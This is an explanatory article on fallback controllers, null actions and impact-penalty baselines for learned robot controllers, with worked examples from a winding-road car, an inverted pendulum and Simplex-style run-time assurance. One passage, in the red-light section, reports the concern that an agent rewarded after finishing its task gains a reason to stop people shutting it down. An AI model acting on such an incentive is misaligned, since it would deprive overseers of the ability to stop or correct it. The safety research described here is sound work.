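# Backup controllers, recovery policies and safety shields as the default action of learned controllers

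## Why a moving robot has no action that does nothing

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a fallback is whatever runs in place of a machine's main controller when that controller fails or seems about to steer the machine into danger. The main controller is often a learned controller, a program whose safety nobody has proved and which its designers trained on demonstrations or by trial and error with a numerical reward. This program is usually a neural network. Fallbacks range from a hand-written routine that brakes a car to a second neural network that moves a robot away from states in which it tends to fall. Drone autopilots, driverless cars and walking robots all have fallbacks.

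Moving robots need a fallback because they have no neutral command. Researchers call a neutral command a null action, or "noop" (for "no operation"). It leaves the world as it would be if the agent, meaning the decision-making system, were absent or switched off. For example, a chess program that returns no move leaves the board as it was. A good deal of theory about safe agents assumes that a null action exists. But when a robot is walking, flying or driving, every command changes what happens next, including a command of zero.

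### Four candidates for doing nothing

A real machine has four obvious candidates for a null action, or noop: zero torque (the motors apply no force), zero velocity, holding the present position, and repeating the last command. In a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time, the first three are the same command, because the agent has no weight or momentum and stays on its square unless pushed. Only repeating the last command can move it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses gridworlds and assumes a noop that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

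A robot arm bolted to a bench comes close to having an action that does nothing. Its motors have to work against gravity, but it can stay still for as long as it has power, and researchers already treat staying still as the arm's way to refuse a task. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, a dataset of robot videos that show hazards to people, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an output as a noop when every dimension of the action stays below 0.01 in absolute value. Training one model to produce noops in hazardous scenes cut its rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%.

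A learned controller may not use a null action even when it has one. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave an empty instruction to six vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In a simulated kitchen, all six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed a task nobody had asked for in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The training data partly explain this. Each demonstration runs from the start of a task to its end, and some research teams delete the steps in which the robot stands still. They do so because an arm that stalls fails its task, though it usually does little other harm. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that policies stalled just before delicate movements, and raised success on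 a real connector-insertion task by 15 to 35 percentage points by nudging the stalled arm.

The candidate do-nothing actions have different effects on a walking biped. With zero torque, the joints go slack and the robot falls. Holding position freezes every joint at its present angle, so the robot stays standing if its centre of mass is above its feet but topples if it is in mid-stride. Repeating the last command has the same effect as holding position if that command was a set of joint angles, but if it was a walking speed, the robot keeps walking.

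The remaining option, zero velocity, is the usual choice. According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), most humanoids respond to an emergency stop by setting the commanded speed to zero and leaving the walking controller to slow the robot down. Slowing down takes braking steps and constant balance corrections, so the "null" command starts a short, demanding manoeuvre. It can fail in a fast run, in a sharp turn or when both feet are off the ground. Long and colleagues trained a policy for stopping and tested it on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, starting from 179,650 postures and speeds drawn from recordings of human movement. It stopped the robot upright in 96.4% of cases. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped off somewhere between 2 and 3 m/s. When an upright stop looks infeasible, their system switches the motors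 to damping, in which the joints resist movement without aiming for any posture, and lets the robot fall.

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, stays in the air only while its motors produce thrust. The manual of Cleanflight, a flight-control program for small drones, describes its "Drop" procedure as "Just kill the motors and disarm (crash the craft)", and ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* page calls disarming the motors "a dangerous option". Zero velocity and holding position both mean hovering, which requires the software to keep estimating where the drone is and adjusting the motors. In the *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* page of the manual for PX4, an open-source autopilot, "Hold" makes a multicopter hover and makes a fixed-wing aircraft, which has to keep moving to stay up, fly in circles. Without a valid position estimate, the drone cannot hold, and the autopilot switches to another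 action, such as a landing or a plain descent.

When a drone running PX4 loses its radio link to the pilot, it flies on, repeating the last known stick position until a timer runs out, and the same manual advises operators to keep the timer short for that reason. Even after switching to a hover, a multicopter travels v²/2a before it stops, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 12 m/s, with a deceleration of 3 m/s², that is 24 metres.

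With zero torque and its wheels straight, a car at speed coasts straight ahead, and on a bend it crashes. Repeating the last command keeps the steering angle, which works only while the bend's radius stays the same. A car moving at 30 m/s cannot hold its position. The driver or the software can command zero velocity, but braking at 6 m/s² takes five seconds and 75 metres, and whether it is safe depends on what is in front of and behind the car.

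An actuator has to do something when the message with its next command is lost, so engineers who control machines over unreliable networks have long had to choose between two of these candidates. Under "zero-input" the actuator applies zero, and under "hold-input" it reuses the last command that arrived. *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses* (2020) attributes the popularity of zero-input mainly to mathematical convenience and rates hold-input as better in most cases, especially while the system is changing from one condition to another. *Formation Control in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) reports earlier findings that neither is superior in general, and recommends choosing by simulation or experiment. On either account, zero is not inherently the harmless command, and the command closest to doing nothing depends on the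 machine and what it was doing a moment before.

### Safe, invariant and recoverable states

In control theory, a system's state is the list of quantities that, together with future commands and disturbances, determine what happens next. A gridworld agent's state on an empty board is one square. For a hovering quadrotor, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) uses fourteen numbers: three each for position, velocity, attitude (the drone's orientation) and the attitude's rate of change, plus total thrust and its rate of change. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and a command, and a policy is a rule that picks a command for each state. Unlike the gridworld agent's state, the drone's state includes velocity, so the dynamics carry the drone somewhere new even when the policy picks a command of zero.

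A cart rolling without friction towards a wall can illustrate the rest. Its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed, and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s².

- The safe set contains the states that violate none of the constraints that the designers wrote down. Here the only constraint is that the cart must not hit the wall, so every state short of the wall is safe, at any speed.
- An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves while a given controller runs. A stationary cart with its brake on stays where it is, so the stationary states short of the wall form an invariant set under braking.
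- The recoverable set contains the states from which a backup controller reaches an invariant set without leaving the safe set. A backup controller is one that engineers keep ready to bring the system to a safe condition and hold it there; for the cart, it is full braking.

A cart moving at v m/s needs v²/4 metres to brake to a stop. Ten metres from the wall, a cart at 6 m/s needs 9 metres and can still stop in time, so its state is recoverable. A cart at 7 m/s needs 12.25 metres. It is still in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but no command can prevent the collision. The command "neither push nor brake" sends both carts into the wall. For the gridworld agent on its empty board, each square is an invariant set under the noop, so every safe state is recoverable. This property makes standing still a sound default for that agent, but a machine with momentum lacks it.

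A humanoid's recoverable set is too complex to calculate with one line of algebra. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" They count a state as recoverable if the fallback has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot from that state to a stable standing pose within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or overstretched joint on the way. The recoverable set depends on the fallback as well as the robot, and a better stopping routine enlarges it.

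Another way around the problem is to redefine the actions. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, the learning agent chooses from a finite library of feedback controllers instead of issuing raw motor commands. Each controller keeps the drone's tracking error inside the same invariant set, so every choice is safe within the model. But every controller flies the drone, so the library still has no action that does nothing.

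### What people want a null action for

People who press an emergency stop rely on the machine being harmless once it is off, which is reasonable for most industrial machinery. The standards define a "Stop Category 0", which removes power, after which the machine coasts or brakes to a standstill. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, use the term "fail-passive gap" for the mismatch between this assumption and a balancing robot, which needs power to stay upright. A walking robot needs active control to stay safe, so if one program is stopped, another must take over.

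The other use is to measure how much an agent changes the world. A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room also wants the vases in the room to stay intact, and cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty is meant to cover the unlisted items by reducing the agent's reward for each departure of the world from a reference state. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that calling an action low-impact requires a "default world" to compare it with. This reference is usually called the baseline. It is used to measure change and does not set a standard of good performance, a distinction that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also draws.

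In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, the agent receives at each time step t

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The function d measures how far sₜ₊₁ deviates from s′ₜ₊₁, the baseline state at the same moment, and β sets the weight of this penalty relative to the task reward. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent would save by walking through a vase but not the reward for making an omelette, so the agent may still break eggs.

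The result then depends on the choice of s′, for which the literature has three main candidates. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since it began. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

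Researchers moved from one baseline to the next because of two kinds of bad behaviour, interference and offsetting. An agent interferes when it prevents changes it did not cause, to keep the world close to the baseline. The starting-state baseline can lead to interference. In one gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt because a meal eaten is a change from the start. An agent offsets when it undoes the results of its own task to return the world to the baseline. The inaction baseline can lead to offsetting. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both behaviours in these examples and is still used. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism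 through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly and never penalises not acting.

Both inaction baselines need a definition of "nothing", and the definitions in the literature differ. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy that always takes the noop. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, writing about low-impact AI in 2017, meant a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. In a gridworld the difference seldom matters. But a quadrotor fifty metres up would still be on the ground if nobody had launched it, falling if somebody had just cut its motors, and hovering if it had received a command of zero velocity. An impact penalty would have a different value when measured against each of these outcomes.

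Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that inaction is not always a safe baseline and called designing a safe one for continuous control an open problem. They suggested replacing inaction with an expert-written policy known to be safe, but warned that writing one takes time and is not always feasible. Control engineers already write such policies for other reasons. Examples are the hover, the emergency brake and the braking step of a humanoid. But a hovering drone is still in the air, using its battery and relying on its position estimate, because somebody chose hovering as its fallback. A robot can therefore have a fallback without having a null action. Can that fallback be a default that serves both as the zero point for measuring an agent's impact and as what is left when people take the agent's control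 away?

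## A car on a winding road: an impact penalty with a null action

In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an impact penalty that uses a null action as its reference works in simple simulated worlds. They also give an example in which it fails, a car on a winding road.

The experiments compared the three baselines in gridworlds where standing still harms nobody. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate of future reward for every combination of state and action and corrects it after each move. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, moving at random at first and never at random in the last 1,000. The researchers then scored its behaviour with a function that the agent could not observe, where 1 meant the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 meant the bad behaviour that the gridworld tested for.

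The researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, for each version of the penalty and kept the one that performed best, so a score of 0 means that none of the eight produced good behaviour. They also gave the program a perfect model of what would follow a noop.

### Sushi and vases

In the sushi world, the belt carries the dish one square closer to the customer after every move the agent makes. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can go left and then down, or step through the sushi's square, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes need the same number of moves and earn the same task reward, and an agent with no impact penalty left the sushi alone most of the time.

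In the vase world, the agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, which leaves plenty of time to put the vase back, but an agent with no penalty almost never did so.

The table shows scores for relative reachability, the paper's own measure of how far the world has departed from the baseline, in the version that also penalises reversible changes. It describes a result in words where the paper's text gives no number.

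| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the sushi) | good |
| Inaction | near 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise inaction | near 1 | good |

A penalty with the wrong baseline did more harm than no penalty. With the starting-state baseline, the agent reliably took the sushi, which it usually ignored when there was no penalty. With the inaction baseline, the penalty for rescuing the vase continued at every step, so the agent put the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized only once, when it lifts the vase and collects the reward, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

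Krakovna and colleagues also varied the measure of deviation, and this choice matters for the car. Relative reachability looks at how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world. An alternative called attainable utility looks at how much reward the agent could collect under each of a set of reward functions. Both fit one formula:

d(s ; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state. The index x runs over the sources of value, which are states for relative reachability and reward functions for attainable utility. Vₓ(s) is the value of s according to x, and wₓ is the weight on x. The function f can be f(z) = max(z, 0), which penalizes only losses relative to the baseline, or f(z) = |z|, which penalizes gains as well.

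A simpler measure, which penalizes only the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, failed in a third gridworld. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and every available push was irreversible. This measure gave every push the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility did not do this, because a box in a corner rules out more future states than a box moved to one side.

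With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three gridworlds. Relative reachability did equally well with the plain inaction baseline if the penalty covered only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset. A designer who also wants to discourage reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline.

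That baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline by then includes the broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The researchers therefore simulated the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent taking noops in each, and compared the results. They call these simulations inaction rollouts.

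### The crash as a reference point

In all of these worlds, an agent that takes the noop stays where it is. At the end of the paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where the default outcome of a noop at any point is a crash. The agent is not penalized for side effects that would also have occurred under the noop, so it can spill coffee in the car without penalty, because the crash would have spilled it too.

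To illustrate how far the problem goes, suppose the people and the car are together worth 100, the coffee 5, and the flow of traffic behind the car 10. A crash reduces all three to 0. Completing the trip earns 50, β is 1, and the penalty is the plain sum of the differences. To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat the road as a single decision with three options.

| What the agent does | Task reward | Score if only losses count | Score if all differences count |
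|---|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully | 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 115 = −65 |
| Drives and spills the coffee | 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 110 = −60 |
| Takes the noop and crashes | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the penalty counts only losses, it is zero in every row, because nothing the agent does can leave the world worse off than the wreck the null action would cause. The agent stays on the road only because the task reward favors it. Holding up traffic would also go unpenalized.

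If the penalty counts every difference from the noop outcome, the agent scores best by crashing. Careful driving preserves 115 units of value that the noop would have destroyed, and the penalty counts each unit as impact. Spilling the coffee improves the score by 5 because it makes the outcome slightly more like the crash.

The agent's preference for crashing also gets stronger as the crash gets worse, so it might stay on the road when carrying a parcel but crash when carrying a family. If V is the value of the people and the car, careful driving scores 50 − (V + 15), or 35 − V. Crashing scores 0, so the agent prefers it to careful driving once V exceeds 35. If the agent can also spill the coffee, it will spill it and keep driving when V is below 40, and crash when V is above 40.

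Changing β does not solve this. Careful driving beats crashing when β is below 50/115, or about 0.43. At β = 0.4, careful driving scores 4 and crashing scores 0, but driving with spilled coffee scores 6. Spilling the coffee always scores 5β more than careful driving, so no positive β makes careful driving the best option. The range of β that prevents the crash also shrinks as the stakes rise. If V is 1,000, β has to be below 0.05.

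A common way to set this weight, described by Lindner and colleagues, is to start with a high value, at which the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent does its job. They warn that the search can jump straight from a weight that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour. Starting high is at least safe for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a winding road crashes.

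Treating the road as one decision also makes the penalty look better than it is, because the stepwise baseline compares states at every step. If a road has ten bends like this one, and the agent is penalized by the full difference at each, the penalty for careful driving totals 1,150, while the reward is still only 50.

### The argument between Krakovna and Turner

Alex Turner first proposed attainable utility as an impact measure in a forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018). His measure never penalises a "privileged null action", but penalises every other action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Gains count as much as losses, because an agent that becomes better at achieving almost any goal has gained power, which Turner wanted the penalty to discourage.

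In the comments, where driving came up, Krakovna objected that a measure that counts gains and losses equally penalizes the agent as much for preventing an event as for causing it. Keeping a car on a highway therefore counts as high impact, because it prevents a crash. Krakovna argued that if the reward for arriving stays constant while the crash gets worse, for example because there are more people at the roadside, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward, and the agent chooses the noop and lets the car crash. Krakovna thought it very important to avoid this failure.

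In Turner's formulation, the cut-off is abrupt. The agent's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the post proves that the agent never selects an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. If one turn of the steering wheel averts a bad enough crash, the penalty for that turn alone can exceed 1, and the agent will then not make it, however much utility the destination offers.

Turner had suggested treating the whole ride as one action, so that switching on a self-driving car is compared with not switching it on. This works with the numbers above. The noop leaves the car parked with everything intact, so a careful ride scores 50, a ride with spilled coffee 45, and a crash −115. The post also explains that dividing the same plan into finer steps can raise the total penalty but never lower it, because changes that cancel out over the whole ride count separately when the penalty is calculated at each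 step.

Krakovna called the idea clever but listed several drawbacks. A single penalty for a whole ride gives a learning agent little information about which of its decisions caused the damage. The comparison now starts when the car is launched, so it is in effect the old inaction baseline, and the agent is penalized for how other people react to the car. Designers may also fail to foresee when the agent will enter a situation where the default is irreversible.

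Turner replied that driving somebody somewhere in the normal way is naturally one kind of action, and conceded that the ordinary form of the penalty is too harsh on it. To handle other people's reactions, Turner relied on another part of the proposal, "intent verification", which restricts the agent to actions that an agent pursuing the same goal without a penalty would also choose. On unforeseen defaults, Turner answered that the agent might just be sitting in a lab, where doing nothing seems fine, and that designers could arrange most settings so that doing nothing is also fine there, by gradually increasing the permitted impact.

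The lab works well for an agent that answers questions or plans experiments, but it does not help an agent that has to control something already in motion. The single-action ride has a similar limit. If the agent only presses the start button, a different program has to steer through the bends, and that program must already be safe. The penalty cannot be used to train that program to steer, because the penalty measures only how the ride turned out.

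There is still a reason to keep the noop in the calculation, which is that Turner wanted the measure to be "shutdown-safe", so that it would penalise any plan that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent halfway through. A drive on a winding road is such a plan, and a passenger would want to know that. But the penalty cannot distinguish a ride that is dangerous only if the driver disappears from one that is dangerous anyway. The post lists this as an open question. Some low-impact plans have high-impact beginnings, and Turner asked for a formulation that would permit them and still be shutdown-safe.

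### A red light

Two years later Krakovna, posting as Vika, described a car for which the noop is harmless most of the time. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), the road is straight, and a car that has accelerated continues at constant speed when the agent does nothing. Further along the road is a red light, with a pedestrian crossing.

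With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, because the inaction rollout predicts the collision. Braking later does not remove this penalty. Once the car is moving, running the light is the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds nothing to the penalty, and stopping would probably add something. The plain inaction baseline works here because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

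Braking at the light is a form of offsetting because it undoes the effect of the agent's own acceleration. The stepwise baseline removed every incentive to offset, including the incentives to put the vase back on the belt and to brake. The post proposes returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for every state in which its task remains done, so that it loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished gains a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

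A commenter on the post asked whether an impact measure should take into account that some defaults are good and others terrible. Vika answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is meant to filter out changes the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen, Vika added, usually requires human input specific to the environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. Turner asked how anybody would know what should happen, but also suggested training a "dumber" inaction policy to represent what normally happens.

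That input is hard to do without in the car example, because only someone who already prefers an intact car to a wreck can say that the wreck is the wrong reference point. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan asked Krakovna how an impact measure could distinguish an agent that incidentally changes next year's weather from one that deliberately sends a hurricane at a city, unless it drew on what people care about. Krakovna thought it was probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values.

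### Starting at speed

The highway is also Lindner and colleagues' main example of an unsafe inaction baseline. They consider the stepwise version particularly vulnerable, because its hypothetical agent lets go of the wheel again at every step. But they also show that going back to the plain inaction baseline, as the red light and the single-action ride both suggest, does not always help. If an agent takes over from a human driver on the highway, the car is already moving in the starting state, so doing nothing from the beginning also leads to a crash. A drone that a pilot hands over in mid-air has the same problem.

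The inaction rollouts cause a further problem because they let the agent take one action and then assume that it does nothing for the rest of the simulation. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump in the simulation but cannot prepare to land. On the winding road, a simulated agent that steers correctly round one bend goes off at the next because it has stopped steering. The rollouts with and without the first steering action both end in a wreck, so comparing them mostly measures how long that action delays it. Lindner and colleagues recommend rollouts in which the agent continues to act, for instance by following its current policy.

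In 2021 they thought that using impact penalties for continuous control required finding a safe baseline first. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested that following the road would be a better default for the car than doing nothing, but had noted that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. The instruction "do nothing" can be given to a cleaning robot, a car or a quadrotor, while "follow the road" makes sense only for the car. Following the road also requires a controller that can see the lane and correct the steering, and somebody has to establish that this controller is safe before using it as the baseline for measuring impact.

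## The Simplex architecture: a verified controller behind an unverified one

The Simplex architecture lets engineers run a controller they cannot prove safe by pairing it with one they can. Lui Sha and colleagues designed it and presented it in a 1998 paper as a way to upgrade control software while the machine keeps running. If the new program is faulty, a simple program takes over.

In a Simplex design, a learned controller, or some other program too complicated to verify, performs the task. A backup controller runs beside it and is simple enough that engineers can prove it keeps the machine safe. At each time step, a decision module, which the engineers also verify, chooses which controller's command to send to the machine.

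This division is particularly useful in commercial aviation, where designers must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Neural networks are often too complex for designers to show this. With a Simplex design, engineers verify the backup controller and the decision module once, and can then retrain or replace the learned controller without repeating the work. The paper uses "run time assurance" for all designs that check commands during operation, including safety filters that adjust a command instead of switching controllers.

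### One control cycle on an inverted pendulum

An inverted pendulum is a pole hinged to a motorised cart, and it falls over unless the cart keeps moving to stay underneath it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the numbers for a standard version. The state x has four components: the cart's position p, its velocity v, the pole's angle from the vertical θ, and the rate ω at which that angle changes. The command is a motor voltage u between −4.95 and 4.95 volts. While the pole is close to upright, the dynamics are approximately linear:

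dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The matrix A and the vector B describe this particular cart, motor and pole. The safe set contains the states in which the cart is within 1 metre of the centre and moving no faster than 1 m/s, and the pole is within 15 degrees of vertical.

The backup controller is one line of arithmetic, with θ in radians:

u = 0.41p + 7.24v + 18.63θ + 3.67ω

If the pole leans to one side, this formula drives the cart towards that side and brings the hinge back under the pole. The engineers then need to know in which states the formula can be relied on, and for this they use a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity that the backup controller always decreases, much as friction always decreases the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. For the pendulum it is

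L(x) = xᵀPx

where P is a 4 × 4 matrix. L is zero when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest in the centre, and positive in every other state. A standard optimisation method finds P and the backup controller's four coefficients together, so that two things are true. Every state with L(x) ≤ 1 satisfies all the safety constraints, and if the backup controller takes over in such a state, L stays at or below 1 from then on. These states, which make up a four-dimensional ellipsoid, are therefore an invariant set under the backup controller, and engineers can use them as the certified part of its recoverable set.

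The ellipsoid is smaller than the safe set. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is momentarily still, L equals 33.93θ², which reaches 1 at about 9.8 degrees. A pole leaning at 12 degrees violates no constraint, and the backup controller might well bring it back upright, but the proof does not cover that state. Hobbs and colleagues warn that sets calculated this way can be much smaller than the largest set a controller could keep safe.

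One control cycle then has four steps:

1. The sensors measure the state x.
2. The learned controller and the backup controller each compute a voltage.
3. The decision module predicts the state one time step ahead if the motor receives the learned controller's voltage.
4. If L is at most 1 in the predicted state, the motor receives that voltage. If not, the backup controller takes over.

For example, suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, the pole is still but leaning by 0.16 radians (about 9 degrees), and the computer updates the voltage every 0.02 seconds. L is 0.87 in this state, and the table gives its value one time step later for three possible voltages.

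| Voltage | L after 0.02 seconds | Result if the learned controller chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.98 V, the backup controller's choice | 0.81 | The learned controller keeps control |
| 0 V | 0.99 | The learned controller keeps control |
| −4.95 V, full power in the wrong direction | 1.38 | The backup controller takes over |

Zero volts, the cart's closest equivalent to a null action, barely passes the decision module's check. A second step at zero volts would raise L to 1.14, so the module would block it.

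The decision module has to switch one step before the state would leave the region, because the backup controller's guarantee covers only the states inside it. If the module waited until L had passed 1, the backup controller would take over in a state where nobody has proved that it works. Phan and colleagues describe several ways to look one step ahead. If the model of the machine is exact, the decision module can simulate one time step, as in the example. If the model is uncertain, it can calculate all the states the machine might reach in that step. Engineers can also shrink the region in advance by the furthest a command can move the state in one step, and have the module switch at the smaller boundary whatever the command is.

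### Neural Simplex: returning control after a failure

In the original design, a single unrecoverable command disabled the learned controller until somebody switched it on again by hand. This suits a faulty software upgrade, but a robot whose learned controller stays disabled might never finish its task. Phan and colleagues therefore added a rule for returning control to the learned controller and a way to retrain it in the meantime, and tested both in simulation.

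For the pendulum, the decision module simulates the learned controller for 10 time steps from the present state and returns control to it if nothing goes wrong. For a wheeled rover that steers among obstacles, the module uses distances instead. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop, and the designers add a margin of 0.21 metres. At top speed, the backup controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 metres. The learned controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. Without the gap between these two distances, the rover could switch rapidly between controllers.

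The rover's backup controller also drives the rover after stopping it. It picks a safe direction at random, turns the rover and drives that way until the decision module returns control or another obstacle makes it brake again.

While the backup controller is in control, the learned controller keeps computing commands, but only a simulator carries them out. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the results to update the learned controller's network. For the rover, the reward is −20,000 for a command that would have been unrecoverable and 10,000 for reaching the target. The algorithm never trains on the backup controller's own commands, because a network that imitated them might perform the task as poorly as the backup controller does.

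A separate pendulum experiment supports training on the network's own mistakes. Phan and colleagues trained some networks in the usual way for a safety filter, replacing each unrecoverable command with the backup controller's command and training on the replacement. Without the filter, these networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 time steps. Networks penalized for their unrecoverable commands produced none. A network trained only on corrected commands gets no training data on what its own commands would have done, so it may be unsafe without the filter.

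The next table shows how the learned controllers did without any backup before and after retraining.

| Simulated system | Runs out of 1,000 with an unrecoverable command, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 976 | 0 |
| Rover | 100 | 8 |
| Artificial pancreas | 1,000 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the pendulum and pancreas networks so that there would be failures to correct. The rover is a better test because its network had already trained for 5 million steps. The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 further runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. Afterwards the network reached the target in 970 of 1,000 runs, up from 865. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training raised the original 865 only to 879, and the network still issued an unrecoverable command in 78 runs. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to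 retraining's focus on states near the switching boundary, whereas ordinary training starts from random positions. The retrained network still issued unrecoverable commands in 8 runs, so it still needed its backup controller.

The artificial pancreas, a controller for an insulin pump, is a rare case in which the backup controller outputs zero. No command can remove insulin from the body, so the most the controller can do about an overdose is turn off the pump. Even this is safe only in some states, because insulin already under the skin keeps lowering the patient's blood sugar after the pump stops. The decision module therefore simulates the patient with the pump off and blocks any dose after which turning off the pump would be too late to prevent dangerously low blood sugar.

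### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans instead of proving the backup

The pendulum has a provable backup controller because its equations are linear near the upright position. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that there is no direct way to construct such a controller when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. In their design, the backup controller can be unverified or even wrong, because the decision module checks each of its plans before relying on it.

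A plan is a sequence of commands. It is "permanently safe" if the machine can carry out each command in turn, and then repeat the last one forever, without violating a constraint under any disturbance the model allows. The machine starts with one such plan stored. In each cycle, the learned controller computes a command, and the backup controller computes a plan that begins with it. The decision module simulates this plan and, if it is permanently safe, stores it in place of the old one. The machine then carries out the new plan's first command, which is the learned controller's. If the decision module rejects the new plan or runs out of time to check it, the machine carries out the next command of the old plan, which is still safe.

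Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. By the safety theorem, the machine never violates a constraint, whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, carrying out its first command leaves a remainder that is also safe, and only another safe plan can replace it.

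A decision module that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem and never let the learned controller act. The transparency theorem therefore gives conditions under which the learned controller's command reaches the machine at every step:

- each command it outputs leaves at least one permanently safe plan available
- the backup controller always finds a permanently safe plan that begins with that command, if there is one
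- the decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

The condition on the backup controller is demanding, since a program that always finds a safe plan may be as hard to build as a verified one. But a backup controller that doesn't meet the condition reduces only the machine's performance, because safety depends on the decision module and the model of the machine. If the real machine encounters a disturbance that the model leaves out, the safety theorem no longer applies.

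Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated robots that started in a circle and had to swap sides. Both controllers used numerical optimisation, and the researchers could make either one unreliable by cutting its calculations short. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the main controller's command 10 times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot version with sensor noise or disturbances, checking a plan took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

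Each robot's plan ended with a command of zero acceleration, repeated forever. This was safe only because the earlier commands had put the robots on paths that would never cross.

The other case study simulated groups of F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The main controller was an ordinary autopilot that steered each aircraft straight across. The learned component was the backup controller, a set of neural networks that compress the large lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The researchers had good reason to distrust these networks, because most analysis of the system had covered only two aircraft, and its turning commands assume an immediate turn, whereas an F-16 has to roll first. They compared the networks acting alone with the same networks behind a decision module that required 1,500 feet (457 metres) between aircraft.

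| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

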